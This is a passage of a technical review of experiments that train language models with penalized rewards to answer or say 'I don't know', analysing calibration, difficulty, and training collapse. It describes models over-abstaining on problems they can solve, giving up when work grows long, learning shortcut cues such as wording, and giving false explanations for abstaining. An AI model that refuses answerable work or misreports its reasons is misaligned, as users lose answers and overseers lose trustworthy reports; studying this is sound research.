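The first increase in the penalty loses by far the fewest correct answers for each wrong answer avoided. Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 removes 5.2 wrong answers per hundred problems and loses 0.9 correct ones. Going from 5 to 10 removes only 2.5 wrong answers and loses 19 correct ones, or about 7.6 for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile when the penalty for an error is ten times the reward for a correct answer. The step from 1 to 2 isn't worthwhile, since it loses about nine correct answers for each error avoided. At a penalty of 2, the model trained at λ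 = 1 scores 75.1 and the one trained at λ = 2 scores 73.7.

Mohamadi and colleagues also plot the results by difficulty level but do not give the numbers. At higher penalties, the models abstained more and made fewer errors across the levels, and their abstentions were concentrated on the harder problems. Coverage fell most at λ = 10. This is a rather weak test of whether abstention follows difficulty, because levels 4 and 5 are adjacent and the experiment included no easy problems.

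Splitting problems by the model's own success rate is closer to what the threshold requires. Bottman and Oblomkov sampled a small model eight times on each grade-school problem before training it under a penalty with a threshold of about 0.75. After training, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved five times or fewer and on 1% of the others. Abstention clearly rose with difficulty, but the model still answered 89% of the problems that had been below the threshold. Training may have raised its success rate above the threshold on some of these problems, but probably not on most of them.

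### Medical exam questions

MedMCQA has no difficulty labels, so it can't show whether abstention rises with difficulty. But the threshold test is much more demanding here, because the λ = 0 model is right only half the time. These are Mohamadi and colleagues' results for Qwen3-1.7B on 4,183 questions, again with 16 samples per question and scores per hundred questions.

| λ | Threshold | Coverage | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Score | Score of the λ = 0 model |
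|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.98% | 49.91% | 50.1% | 50.1 | 50.1 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 53.76% | 21.87% | 59.3% | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 66.7% | 21.06% | 5.17% | 75.5% | 5.6 | −49.8 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 7.25% | 0.94% | 87.0% | 1.6 | −199.5 |

All three penalized models in the table pass, even at λ = 2 and λ = 5, where a model that answered every question would fail badly. This is better evidence of selective abstention than the MATH results at the same penalties. The practical gain at λ = 5 is small. The model answers about one question in fourteen and scores 1.6 points per hundred questions more than a model that never answers. The λ = 10 model answered almost nothing.

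Across the three subjects, the λ = 1 models abstained more often where the λ = 0 models had lower success rates, as expected. The λ = 0 models solved 88% of the MATH problems, 84% of the puzzles and 50% of the medical questions, and the λ = 1 models abstained on 6%, 20% and 46%, respectively. The comparison is rough because the model, the prompt and the length of training also differed between subjects.

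Jha and colleagues did not split their results by difficulty, but the same medical questions were harder for Granite-3.3-2B than for Qwen-3-4B, which was much more accurate before training.

| Reward for abstaining | Equivalent λ | Threshold | Granite abstained | Granite conditional accuracy | Qwen abstained | Qwen conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.33 | 25% | 0% | 49% | 0% | 61% |
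| −0.25 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 7% | 50% | 6.5% | 64% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 78% | 71% | 16% | 67% |
| 0.3 | 1.86 | 65% | 100% | none answered | 41% | 82% |

The models passed the threshold test in every setting where they answered any questions. Granite's jump in abstention from 7% to 78% is much steeper than any of Qwen's, but the test set was small, so its conditional accuracy of 71% comes from only about 15 correct answers out of 21. Qwen also became more selective. At the highest reward for abstaining, it gave 22 fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer correct ones per hundred questions than before training, when it had twice as many correct answers as wrong ones.

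The same method did much worse on MATH. Granite replied "I don't know" to only 0.03% of problems before training, and to none after reinforcement learning alone. Jha and colleagues then added a supervised stage that trained it to reply "I don't know" to problems it had answered wrongly. After that stage, increasing the reward for abstaining from −0.95 to 0 raised abstention from 5.4% to 96.1%.

The remaining answers were no more reliable, although the models seemed to respond sensibly to the penalty. Accuracy on the problems they answered never reached the 49.6% that the untrained model achieved by answering everything. At a reward of −0.5, the trained model answered 21.3% of problems correctly and 33.7% wrongly. Random abstention by the original model at the same rate would have given about 28% correct and 28% wrong. From a reward of −0.1 upward, the models' accuracy fell below their thresholds,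 but they answered so few problems that this could be chance. Jha and colleagues attribute this method's poor results to the supervised stage, after which about 60% of replies were abstentions, and think that reinforcement learning couldn't undo the damage.

### Factual questions

Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL, which trains at λ = 1, on four sets of factual questions. Here, questions can count as harder if a similar model trained without the penalty gets fewer of them right. Their model trained only for accuracy can serve as this reference because it almost always answers. The table covers Llama-3.1-8B with and without web pages or other documents to consult. NQ consists of questions people typed into a search engine, while HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several facts.

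| Test set | Documents supplied | Reference model's accuracy | Abstained | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | No | 47.4% | 25.3% | 58.6% |
| CRAG | No | 42.8% | 45.0% | 70.4% |
| HotpotQA | No | 40.2% | 47.9% | 63.7% |
| MuSiQue | No | 16.4% | 75.8% | 33.9% |
| HotpotQA | Yes | 62.9% | 32.8% | 77.8% |
| CRAG | Yes | 60.3% | 24.0% | 74.5% |
| NQ | Yes | 59.5% | 21.4% | 68.3% |
| MuSiQue | Yes | 26.1% | 69.1% | 48.5% |

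Without documents, abstention rises at every step as the reference model's accuracy falls. With documents, the first three sets are about equally hard and their order reverses, but MuSiQue still differs greatly from them. The model also abstained more on every set without documents, even though the questions were the same.

On MuSiQue, the model abstains often, but not often enough, because its conditional accuracy is below the 50% threshold both with and without documents. The same is true of Qwen2.5-7B, the other model tested on all four sets. The MuSiQue results therefore pass only the weakest test, which is that the models abstain most on the hardest set. Both models would score slightly higher by never answering a MuSiQue question, though with documents the gain would be less than one point per hundred questions for either model.

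Wei and colleagues also tracked abstention on individual questions during training. The share of abstentions rose in groups of samples that contained abstentions and wrong answers but no correct answer, and fell in groups that contained abstentions and at least one correct answer. This is evidence that the model was responding to its own chance of success on each question, not only to the kind of test set.

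The failure is clearer at stricter thresholds. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, with its long reasoning switched off, using four variants of a penalized reward. They tested the resulting models at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7. Averaged over both thresholds, the models answered between 28% and 46% of the questions in TriviaQA and between 10% and 23% of those in NQ, the harder set. But only 42–52% of their NQ answers were correct, so all four scored below zero, which is what a model that never answers would score. Only one scored above zero on TriviaQA. With NQ included, all four therefore pass only the weakest test.

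Training contributed little even to that pass. Before training, the same model answered 79% of TriviaQA questions and 57% of NQ questions when the prompt stated the threshold, a gap of 22 percentage points. After training, it abstained far more on both datasets, but the gap was still between 15 and 23 points.

The grading makes these results look worse than they are. Terven and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched one of the listed forms. When they reviewed 150 responses, they found that 40 of the 62 the program had marked wrong were correct. They hadn't chosen the responses at random, so the review doesn't give an overall error rate, but it makes the failure on NQ less certain.

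### A rise without an error penalty

The most detailed figures by difficulty come from a method that doesn't penalize wrong answers. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write its reasoning, then a short judgement of whether that reasoning is reliable, and then an answer or "I don't know". They taught the format in a brief supervised stage, then trained the model with GRPO on grade-school problems from GSM8K, using 16 samples per problem. The table shows how often their 7-billion-parameter model abstained.

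| Test set | Difficulty label | Abstention, from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | Levels 1 to 5 | 3.2%, 8.5%, 15.1%, 22.4%, 31.8% |
| GSM8K | 2 steps, 3–4 steps, 5 or more | 2.1%, 5.4%, 14.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (science exams) | Elementary, middle and high school | 2.8%, 6.5%, 13.4% |

Abstention rises with each step up in difficulty on all three sets. The overall rate on MATH is less certain, because Huang and colleagues give coverage as 83.5% in one place and 82.7% in another.

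The reward for abstaining depends on whether any of the group's 16 samples is correct. If none is, an abstention earns 4 points. If at least one is, an abstention loses 4 points and each correct answer earns 12. A wrong final answer earns 0 points in either case. A separate term subtracts 2 points for a mistaken written judgement, such as endorsing a wrong draft answer, but not for a wrong final answer.

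This reward favors abstaining only when the success rate is very low. Suppose a problem has success rate $p$ and the other 15 samples all attempt an answer. They all fail with probability $(1-p)^{15}$, so, leaving aside the terms for format and judgement, abstaining earns $8(1-p)^{15} - 4$ on average and answering earns $12p$. Abstaining earns more only when $p$ is below about 0.04, the same threshold as with λ = 0.04. A model that followed this reward exactly would attempt a problem it solved one time in ten, whereas even with λ = 1 it would abstain on any problem it solved less than half the time.

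Huang and colleagues checked the abstentions against 64 fresh samples per problem. On MATH, 78.4% of the abstentions were on problems that none of the 64 samples solved, and the model abstained on 65.7% of all such problems. These results fit the reward reasonably well, but they are weak evidence about calibration at a higher penalty, because a problem solved in 20 of 64 samples counts as one the model should answer.

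The results by level pass the weakest test, but they can't be checked against a stronger one because Huang and colleagues don't report conditional accuracy for each level. Conditional accuracy over all of MATH is 61.0%, which would pass at λ = 1 and fail at λ = 2.

They also trained the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, with TruthRL's reward, and tried a version that only had a prompt inviting it to abstain. The table compares results on an easier set, GSM8K, and a harder one, MATH. The last column is the score per hundred MATH problems at λ = 1.

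| Method | Not answered, GSM8K | Not answered, MATH | Correct, MATH | Conditional accuracy, MATH | Score, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO for accuracy only | 0% | 0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | −0.6 |
| Prompt only | 9.1% | 28.5% | 38.7% | 54.1% | 5.9 |
| TruthRL's reward (λ = 1) | 7.3% | 15.0% | 48.7% | 57.3% | 12.4 |
| REIN | 6.2% | 16.5% | 50.9% | 61.0% | 18.3 |

Abstention rose most steeply with difficulty in the prompt-only version, which had no abstention training. That version also scored lowest of the three that abstain, because it left unanswered many problems that the trained models solved. Abstention rose similarly with REIN and with TruthRL's reward, although only one of them penalizes wrong answers.

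## Checking what the abstention responds to

Abstention can rise with difficulty because a model responds to its own chance of solving each problem, or because it responds to some feature that hard problems share, such as their length or wording. Both produce the same curve, and both can raise the reward during training. They lead to different behavior on problems where the feature is a poor guide to the model's chance of success. For example, a model that responds to wording will skip easy problems written in complicated language and attempt hard ones written in plain language.

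### What else separates hard puzzles from easy ones

In the logic puzzles of Mohamadi and colleagues, the difficulty label comes from the wording, so a program could assign it with little more than a text search. The paper includes an easy and a hard puzzle about the same five islanders. The phrase "if and only if" appears in four of the hard puzzle's five statements and in none of the easy puzzle's. A model could therefore abstain much more often on hard puzzles than on easy ones without estimating its own chance of success.

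The token limit is another possible explanation, because the starting model ran past it on 90% of hard puzzles and only 25% of easy ones. Even if every finished answer were correct, at λ = 1 an attempt at a hard puzzle would earn 0.1 − 0.9 × 1.5 = −1.25 on average, while an attempt at an easy one would earn 0.75 − 0.25 × 1.5 = +0.375. Early in training, a model could therefore learn from the limit alone to skip hard puzzles and answer easy ones. Truncation soon became rare, but the model could have kept a habit of giving up early. Such abstentions aren't necessarily wrong, because a model that can't finish a puzzle within the limit can't solve it under the rules. But the habit might persist even if someone later raised the limit.

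The prompt's advice to abstain if a puzzle seems too complex or would take too many tokens could also affect which puzzles the model skips. The advice produced almost no abstention at λ = 0, but once a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile, the model could use it to choose what to skip, and a puzzle can seem complex without having a low success rate. The MATH and medical results are easier to interpret because their prompts mention neither complexity nor a token limit.

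### How the reference model does on the abstained problems

The best evidence that abstention follows difficulty is the λ = 0 reference model's performance on the problems that each penalized model skips in at least half of its samples. The table gives the results from Mohamadi and colleagues. The last column is approximate and calculated from the other figures.

| Test set | λ | Problems mostly abstained on | λ = 0 success on them | λ = 0 success on the rest |
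|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 154 (6%) | 33.6% | 92% |
| MATH | 2 | 200 (8%) | 41.4% | 93% |
| MATH | 5 | 321 (13%) | 54.8% | 93% |
| MATH | 10 | 878 (35%) | 75.2% | 96% |
| MedMCQA | 1 | 2,020 (48%) | 37.6% | 62% |
| MedMCQA | 2 | 3,448 (82%) | 43.6% | 80% |
| MedMCQA | 5 | 3,958 (95%) | 47.6% | 94% |

If abstention were random, the fourth column would show about 88.5% for MATH and 50.1% for MedMCQA, the λ = 0 model's overall success rates. The 154 MATH problems in the top row are 6% of the set but account for about 35% of the λ = 0 model's wrong answers.

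MATH's difficulty levels can't explain this. Level 5 makes up about half of these problems, so the λ = 0 model must solve more than 75% of level 5 even if all its mistakes fall there. If a model abstained at random within level 5, the λ = 0 model would solve more than 75% of the skipped problems, compared with the 33.6% in the table. A finer cue, such as the topic of the problem, could still explain some of it.

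As the penalty rises, the success rate on the abstained problems moves back towards the overall rate. Much of this is arithmetic. Let $b$ be the λ = 0 model's overall success rate, $f$ the share of problems abstained on, $s$ the success rate on those problems and $r$ the rate on the rest. Then

$$b = fs + (1-f)r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \ge \frac{b-(1-f)}{f},$$

because $r$ can't exceed 1. When $f$ approaches 1, $s$ has to approach $b$. On MedMCQA at λ = 5, the lowest possible value of $s$ is 47.2%, and the actual value is 47.6%. A gap of 2.5 points from the overall rate looks negligible, but it is close to the largest gap that a model abstaining on 95% of the questions could have.

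The gap between the abstained problems and the rest is more informative. On MedMCQA it widens with the penalty, from 24 points at λ = 1 to 46 at λ = 5. On MATH it narrows from 58 points to 20. This is because the λ = 0 model makes few mistakes on MATH, so a model that skips a third of the problems has to skip many that it could solve.

Mohamadi and colleagues also point out that answering the abstained problems with the λ = 0 model would lose points in every row. For MATH at penalties of 1, 2 and 5, this supports the claim that abstention follows difficulty. In the other rows the loss is nearly automatic, because the λ = 0 model's overall success rate is below the threshold or, on MedMCQA at λ = 1, about level with it.

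The paper has no such comparison for the puzzles, where wording, token limit and prompt are hardest to separate from difficulty.

### Solvable puzzles that the models skip

For the puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues instead give individual examples of over-abstention, listing five puzzles that the λ = 0 model usually solved and the λ = 10 model usually skipped. The last column gives the average reward for answering at λ = 10, based on the λ = 0 model's success rate.

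| λ = 0 success | λ = 10 abstention | λ = 10 correct | Reward for answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 71.9% | 28.1% | +1.00 |
| 100% | 68.8% | 31.2% | +1.00 |
| 98.4% | 78.1% | 21.9% | +0.83 |
| 87.5% | 100% | 0% | −0.38 |
| 85.9% | 100% | 0% | −0.55 |

They write that, in the strongest cases, the λ = 10 model always abstains on puzzles with λ = 0 success rates of 85–100%. Their own figures show something milder. The two puzzles it always skipped had success rates of 86% and 88%, which are below the 91% threshold, so abstaining on them follows the rule. (The percentages imply 64 samples per puzzle, so the true rates could be slightly above the threshold, but then little would depend on the choice.)

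The λ = 10 model's clear mistakes were on the three puzzles with success rates of 98% or more. It skipped these in 69–78% of attempts, but was correct every time it answered. Such mistakes also occur with a lower penalty. The λ = 1 model abstained in 53.1% of its attempts at a puzzle that the λ = 0 model solved 84.4% of the time, although answering with that success rate would earn 0.69 on average.

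One transcript suggests how this happens. On a puzzle with seven islanders, the λ = 10 model assumed that Harper was a knight, found a contradiction, and then assumed that Harper was a knave. It then wrote "This is getting complicated" and abstained. The λ = 0 model continued from the same point and solved the puzzle. A tendency to stop when the work becomes long is a more natural explanation here than lost skill. The λ = 1 model also often solves a puzzle it abstained on when asked again.

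These are chosen examples, and the paper doesn't report how common they are. The λ = 0 model's success rate on a puzzle can also be a misleading guide to whether the λ = 1 model should attempt it. The λ = 0 model answered one puzzle wrongly in 93.8% of attempts, which suggests abstaining. The λ = 1 model answered the same puzzle correctly in 42.2% of attempts and wrongly in only 9.4%, so 82% of its answers were right, well above its threshold.

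### The reasons that models write down

Mohamadi and colleagues also sorted 44 of the puzzle models' abstentions by the reason stated in the text. In 59% of them the model cited time or effort, with phrases such as "This is taking too long". In 23% it called the puzzle too hard, in 14% it had reached a contradiction or similar dead end, and in 5% it mentioned the number of cases to check. Time or effort was the main reason at penalties of 1 and 2, while the λ = 10 model more often cited difficulty.

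The model worded its reasons for abstaining similarly whether the abstention avoided an error or gave up a correct answer. The researchers reasonably expected this, since a model can't see the reference answer and has to go by how hard the problem seems. The stated reasons therefore don't help separate good abstentions from bad ones.

The references to time fit the token-limit explanation, and they echo a prompt that mentions both complexity and a limit. They also fit the explanation that abstention responds to the chance of success, because an attempt that has already run long may be more likely to fail.

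Mohamadi and colleagues' λ = 0 transcript includes "I think I'm stuck here", followed by a wrong answer, which contradicts their claim that self-monitoring phrases such as "I'm stuck" never appear at λ = 0. In that example, the penalty seems to have changed what the model does after getting stuck more than whether it notices that it is stuck.

The reasons models give for abstaining can be wrong. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three released models whether they had abstained on true-or-false logic questions because they weren't capable enough or because nobody could answer from the information given. The models chose the second explanation in 94.6% to 100% of cases, although every question had an answer. A model's explanation for abstaining can therefore suggest hypotheses, but these need to be tested.

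### REIN's written reflections

Reflections written before the answer might be more useful, because they could affect the decision. The REIN model of Huang and colleagues evaluates its draft solution in a written reflection before it answers or abstains. The researchers say they altered the reflection to test whether it affects the final reply, but they don't report the results of that test. They do report how drafts turned into final replies on 3,220 questions from four test sets.

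| Draft | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong | No answer | Share with no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,399 | 22 | 33 | 1.3% |
| Wrong | 82 | 455 | 210 | 28.1% |

The "no answer" column is mostly explicit abstentions but seems to include a few malformed replies. The model withheld an answer about 20 times as often after a wrong draft as after a correct one. Difficulty labels alone can't explain this gap, so something more specific about the question or the attempt must affect the decision. The lowest abstention rate Huang and colleagues report for any difficulty group is 2.1%, on two-step grade-school problems. If abstention depended only on the group, the model would have withheld at least 2.1% of its correct drafts, but it withheld only 1.3%.

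The decision to abstain may not depend on the written reflection. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for accurate reflections and kept the reward for abstaining, the model approved 20% of its wrong drafts on grade-school problems, compared with 11% for the full model. Its abstentions hardly changed, with coverage going from 93.8% to 93.5% and conditional accuracy from 90.6% to 90.2%. If the decision depended mainly on the reflection, less accurate reflections should have made it noticeably worse. In eight replies, the full model judged its draft to be correct and then abstained. Swapping a favourable reflection for an unfavourable one, with the draft unchanged, would test the reflection's effect directly.

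### Confidence and prompt effects without penalty training

Researchers have tested rival explanations for abstention more directly in released models, though these may abstain for different reasons from models trained under a penalty. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions, first without a way to abstain and then with one. They measured the model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen option in the first round, and used it to predict abstention in the second.

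They compared confidence with three other predictors of abstention: difficulty, measured as GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the options reordered; how closely retrievable text matched the question; and numerical summaries of the question's wording and topic. Confidence had about ten times the effect of any of these, and difficulty added almost nothing once the statistical model included confidence. No one has published a comparable analysis of the puzzle results.

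GPT-4o chose poorly which questions to decline. It declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. If its answers stayed the same between rounds, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. Abstention that follows a model's confidence can therefore still remove many correct answers.

Kumaran and colleagues then altered confidence inside another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its internal activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, and added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model worked on new questions. Abstention fell from 66.5% at the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% at the strongest shift towards high confidence. This shows that the difference in activity affects the decision to abstain, but part of the effect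 follows from how they defined confidence. They defined high confidence as a large margin between the best answer and the option to abstain, so the difference also encodes a preference for answering.

The answer choices in the prompt also affect how often a model abstains. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a third choice to true-or-false logic questions, the three models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. A third choice called "Triangular" or "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, apparently because the models treated it as a way to express uncertainty. Abstention rose with the number of steps in the proof, but it could exceed 20% even on proofs of one to three steps. Abstention can therefore rise with difficulty even when the added option causes much of it.

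Without the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the questions they had abstained on. Ling and colleagues take this as proof that the models could answer these questions. But a model that could reliably answer only a third of them and guessed on the rest would score about the same, because guessing is right half the time on such questions. Whether abstaining was a mistake also depends on the penalty, since an average success rate of 66% is well above the threshold for answering at λ = 1 and just below it at λ = 2.

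Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions had much less effect, with abstention between 0.2% and 7.4%. This is mildly reassuring about the medical experiments, where "I don't know" was a fifth option.

### Checks that separate the explanations

The check that takes the least compute needs no new training. It compares how often the penalized model abstains on easy and hard puzzles with the same reference success rate, number of islanders and prompt length. If abstention depends on the chance of success, the two abstention rates should be close. With 200 puzzles in each group, the standard error of the difference is at most about five percentage points, so a gap of more than ten points would be good evidence that something else affects abstention.

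Noise in the measured solve rates can bias this comparison. If the reference model solves a hard puzzle and an easy puzzle in 15 of 16 attempts each, the result on the hard puzzle is more likely to be due to luck. The selected hard puzzles will then be harder than their solve rates suggest, and a well-calibrated model should abstain on them more often. Drawing new samples after the selection and matching the groups again on both sets of samples reduces this bias, and using more samples per puzzle reduces it further.

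Matching puzzles on solution length tests whether the model abstains to avoid effort. Length should be measured on the reference model's responses, because abstaining early shortens the penalized model's own. The most useful puzzles are those the reference model solves reliably but at length. If the penalized model often abstains on these, that would suggest it gives up when the work is long, whatever its chance of success.

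Rewording the puzzles without changing their meaning tests whether abstention responds to wording. A rewrite can simplify a statement, as when "Henry is a knight if and only if Victoria is a knight" becomes "Henry and Victoria are the same kind". It can also complicate one, as when "Henry is a knave" becomes "Henry is a knave if and only if knights tell the truth", which is equivalent because knights always do. The reference model has to attempt both versions, because rewording may also change its success rate. If that rate stays the same but abstention changes, the penalized model is responding to the wording.

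The token limit needs two tests. The first changes only the number in the prompt, for example from 4,000 to 16,000, and leaves the real limit alone. This should barely change the chance of success, so abstention should barely change either. The second raises the real limit for both the reference model and the penalized one. Abstention should then fall on the puzzles where extra tokens raise the success rate and stay the same on the others. Both models were trained with a limit of 4,096 tokens, so a fair test would retrain them at the longer limit.

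The last check removes the prompt's advice about complexity and length but still allows "I don't know". Prompt wording alone can have large effects. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written system prompt increased abstention on their unanswerable questions. Testing an already trained model with the shorter prompt is quick, but the unfamiliar prompt could change the model's behaviour. Training a new pair of models with the shorter prompt, at λ = 0 and λ = 1, avoids this problem. If the new λ = 1 model still abstains mainly on puzzles that the new λ = 0 model fails, including within each difficulty label, the prompt's advice isn't needed to explain which puzzles the model abstains on.

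## When training ends in answering nothing or everything

Some training runs with a penalty for wrong answers end with the model abstaining on nearly every question (collapse) or answering nearly every question, without ever producing selective abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov got both outcomes from one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by changing only the penalty.

They trained it on grade-school problems from GSM8K, where 70.1% of its answers were correct before training. With a success rate of $p$, answering every problem earns nothing on average at the break-even penalty,

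$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.701}{0.299} = 2.34.$$

They ran 100 training steps at penalties on either side of this value. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of held-out problems.

| Penalty λ | Multiple of break-even | Threshold | Runs | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.9 | 0.8 | 65% | 1 | 3% |
| 2.9 | 1.25 | 75% | 1 | 6% |
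| 9.4 | 4 | 90% | 2 | 99% or more in both |

Neither extreme follows the threshold rule. At the two lowest penalties, the model answered most of the problems whose success rate was below the threshold. At λ = 9.4, it abstained even on problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training, though most of those problems were probably worth answering. Only the run at λ = 2.9 was noticeably selective, abstaining mainly on harder problems.

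The cause is probably the spillover of updates from one problem to others. Suppose the model answers each of $N$ problems with the same probability $h$, and an update on any problem affects all of them equally. The pushes towards answering then add up to something proportional to

$$h(1-h)\,(1+\lambda)\,N\,(\bar p - t),$$

where $\bar p$ is the mean success rate and $t$ the threshold. Only the mean matters, so easy and hard problems move in the same direction, towards answering below the break-even penalty and towards abstaining above it.

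Real models can come close to this. Bottman and Oblomkov studied two logic models and two code models that choose between a claim that earns a fixed reward unchecked and a claim they have to prove. Before training, they measured the spillover by comparing gradients on items where the unchecked claim is right with gradients on items where it is wrong. A ratio of 1 means that an update on the first kind of item moves the model's verdict on the second kind as much as an update on the second kind does. They report four ratios, between 0.89 and 1.03, but no figure for abstention.

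### The race between better answers and fewer answers

The run at λ = 2.9 started with accuracy below its break-even threshold of 75%, but it ended up answering 94% of problems. Its accuracy on the training problems it answered passed the threshold within 40 steps. Some of this rise could have come from skipping hard problems, but most of it was probably real improvement, because accuracy also rose from 71% to 79% in a run at λ = 0.59, where the model hardly abstained.

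Bottman and Oblomkov describe such runs as a race between the success rate rising and the answers disappearing. While the success rate is below the threshold, training makes answers rarer, but it also favours correct answers over wrong ones, so the success rate rises. If it passes the threshold while the model is still answering often, training begins to favour answering, and the model keeps answering. If the answers disappear first, there are none left to improve. At λ = 9.4, the success rate reached only 80% in one run and 77% in the other, well short of the 90% needed, and answers disappeared from the training samples between steps 40 and 80.

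They tested this explanation on a logic task in which the model judged whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. Answering that it followed earned a fixed reward even without a valid proof, much like answering "I don't know". Answering that it didn't follow earned a different reward, but only if the model listed everything that did follow and a program accepted the list. In a control condition, this second reward was given at random, regardless of the program's verdict, as often as the starting model's lists had been valid. The average reward for these attempts was therefore the same in both conditions at first, but the random reward didn't encourage the model to improve its lists.

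These experiments can be compared by the ratio of the success rate to the threshold, where 1 is break-even. At a starting ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real checker attempted fewer lists at first but then recovered, giving the checked verdict on 68–85% of the items that called for it, while all four control models collapsed. Across nine matched pairs that started below 1, five of the models trained with the checker survived and none of the controls did.

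Only runs that started close to break-even improved enough to recover. At a ratio of 0.80, every run on this task collapsed. On a harder version of the task, Bottman and Oblomkov predicted before training that each run starting at 0.92 had a 4–13% chance of recovering within 160 steps, and none of the three did. The grade-school runs fit this pattern, since λ = 2.9 corresponds to a ratio of 0.94 and λ = 9.4 to 0.78. Those runs had no random-reward control, so they are weaker evidence for a race.

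### Starting with a low penalty

If success rates rise during training, a penalty that is too high for the starting model may suit it later. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore suggest training on generous terms first and tightening them once the model's current success rate exceeds the new threshold. For abstention, this means starting with a low λ and raising it.

The gain can be modest. The grade-school model reached 79% accuracy under a low penalty, which raises its break-even penalty from 2.3 to about 3.8. That would make λ = 3 safe but not λ = 9.4, which requires 90% accuracy.

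The schedule was tested only on the logic task. On the harder version, 200 steps of training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. Training then switched to a payoff at which the original model had started with a ratio of 0.92. In three runs, the model prepared this way gave the checked verdict on at least 67% of the items that called for it throughout, and ended at 78–82%. Models trained at that payoff from the start fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. On the easier version, the only prepared run avoided a drop that occurred in all four unprepared runs.

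Abstention may be less suited to this schedule, because the lenient first phase also discourages "I don't know". The λ = 0 model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MATH abstained in only 0.08% of its responses, or one or two in a batch of 2,048. Raising the penalty at that point gives GRPO very few abstentions to reinforce. Starting with a low positive penalty and a prompt that invites abstention seems better than starting at λ = 0, though this is untested. KARL, an earlier method that Bottman and Oblomkov discuss, also has an exploration stage before its abstention stage, because a fixed reward had caused over-abstention that began early and persisted.

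### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse

The KL penalty keeps a model close to the starting model, which usually answers nearly everything. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* why this does not safeguard against collapse.

They treat the choice between answering and abstaining as a single decision. Let $v=\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$ be the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ its starting value and $\beta$ the weight of the KL penalty. The gradient with respect to $v$ on a problem is

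$$h(1-h)\,\big[(1+\lambda)p-\lambda-\beta(v-v_0)\big].$$

The first two terms in the bracket come from the reward and the last comes from the KL penalty. The factor $h(1-h)$ multiplies all of them and approaches zero as the model stops answering. The KL penalty's pull towards the starting model therefore fades along with the reward signal when the model is furthest from where it started.

The pull is also weak compared with the reward terms inside the bracket. Suppose λ = 4.5, $p$ = 0.3 and β = 0.001, and the model's answer rate has fallen from 99% to 0.1%. The reward terms come to −2.85. The log-odds have moved by 11.5, so the pull is only 0.0115, about 250 times smaller. The total penalty for never answering is small too. For a model that initially answered 88% of problems, it is β ln(1/0.12), or about 0.002 points per problem.

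In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions. First, the mean success rate is below the threshold, so answering everything loses points on average. Second, the decisions on different problems depend on a shared internal signal with a limited range. If the model could adjust its decision on each problem separately, each decision would settle close to the one the threshold rule gives. Third, the model can abstain during training. A model that always answers and reports its confidence can't collapse in this way, and they recommend this fix.

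The first condition is easy to meet on hard factual questions. Che and colleagues infer that training on such questions with a penalty of 1 would at first push 33 of the 36 models in the original AA-Omniscience ranking towards abstaining. Their inference assumes that models decline the questions they are least confident about.

This kind of collapse doesn't show up as a drop in the average reward, which rises from a negative value towards zero as the model stops answering. In theory the model eventually recovers, because it slowly learns from its few remaining answers to favour the problems worth answering, but this can take far longer than a normal training run.

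### Collapse in models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

Che and colleagues tested the theory on two Qwen2.5 models with short factual questions, using a threshold of 0.82 (λ = 4.5). The model's success rate was between 15% and 35% on 80% of the training questions and at least 90% on the rest. Its first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the probability of answering exactly. Training updated all the model's parameters, included a KL penalty and did not divide by the standard deviation.

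In all three runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on questions it could answer well. Across 500 such held-out questions, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten steps, and was at most 0.00002 at step 8,000. When forced to answer them, the model was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge.

The reward signal from the hard questions was the cause. In a matched control that removed only this signal, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout. At the end of the main runs, the gradient from the reward was 0 on a fixed set of test prompts, and the gradient from the KL penalty was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control, the reward gradient was 108.

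The 7-billion-parameter model started differently, answering only about half of the questions it could answer when the prompt offered abstention. Its one run also collapsed within ten steps, and the median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. The median recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and ended at 1.0, but the mean was only 0.65, so the model was still declining many questions it could answer. The puzzle runs of Mohamadi and colleagues lasted 312 steps, far too short to show a recovery this late.

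These experiments are good evidence that hard questions can make a model abstain on easy ones, but the conditions were severe. The mean success rate, corrected for grading errors, was about 46%, only 0.56 times the threshold. The model also had to decide whether to answer before doing any work, whereas a reasoning model can attempt a problem first, which should help it tell easy problems from hard ones.

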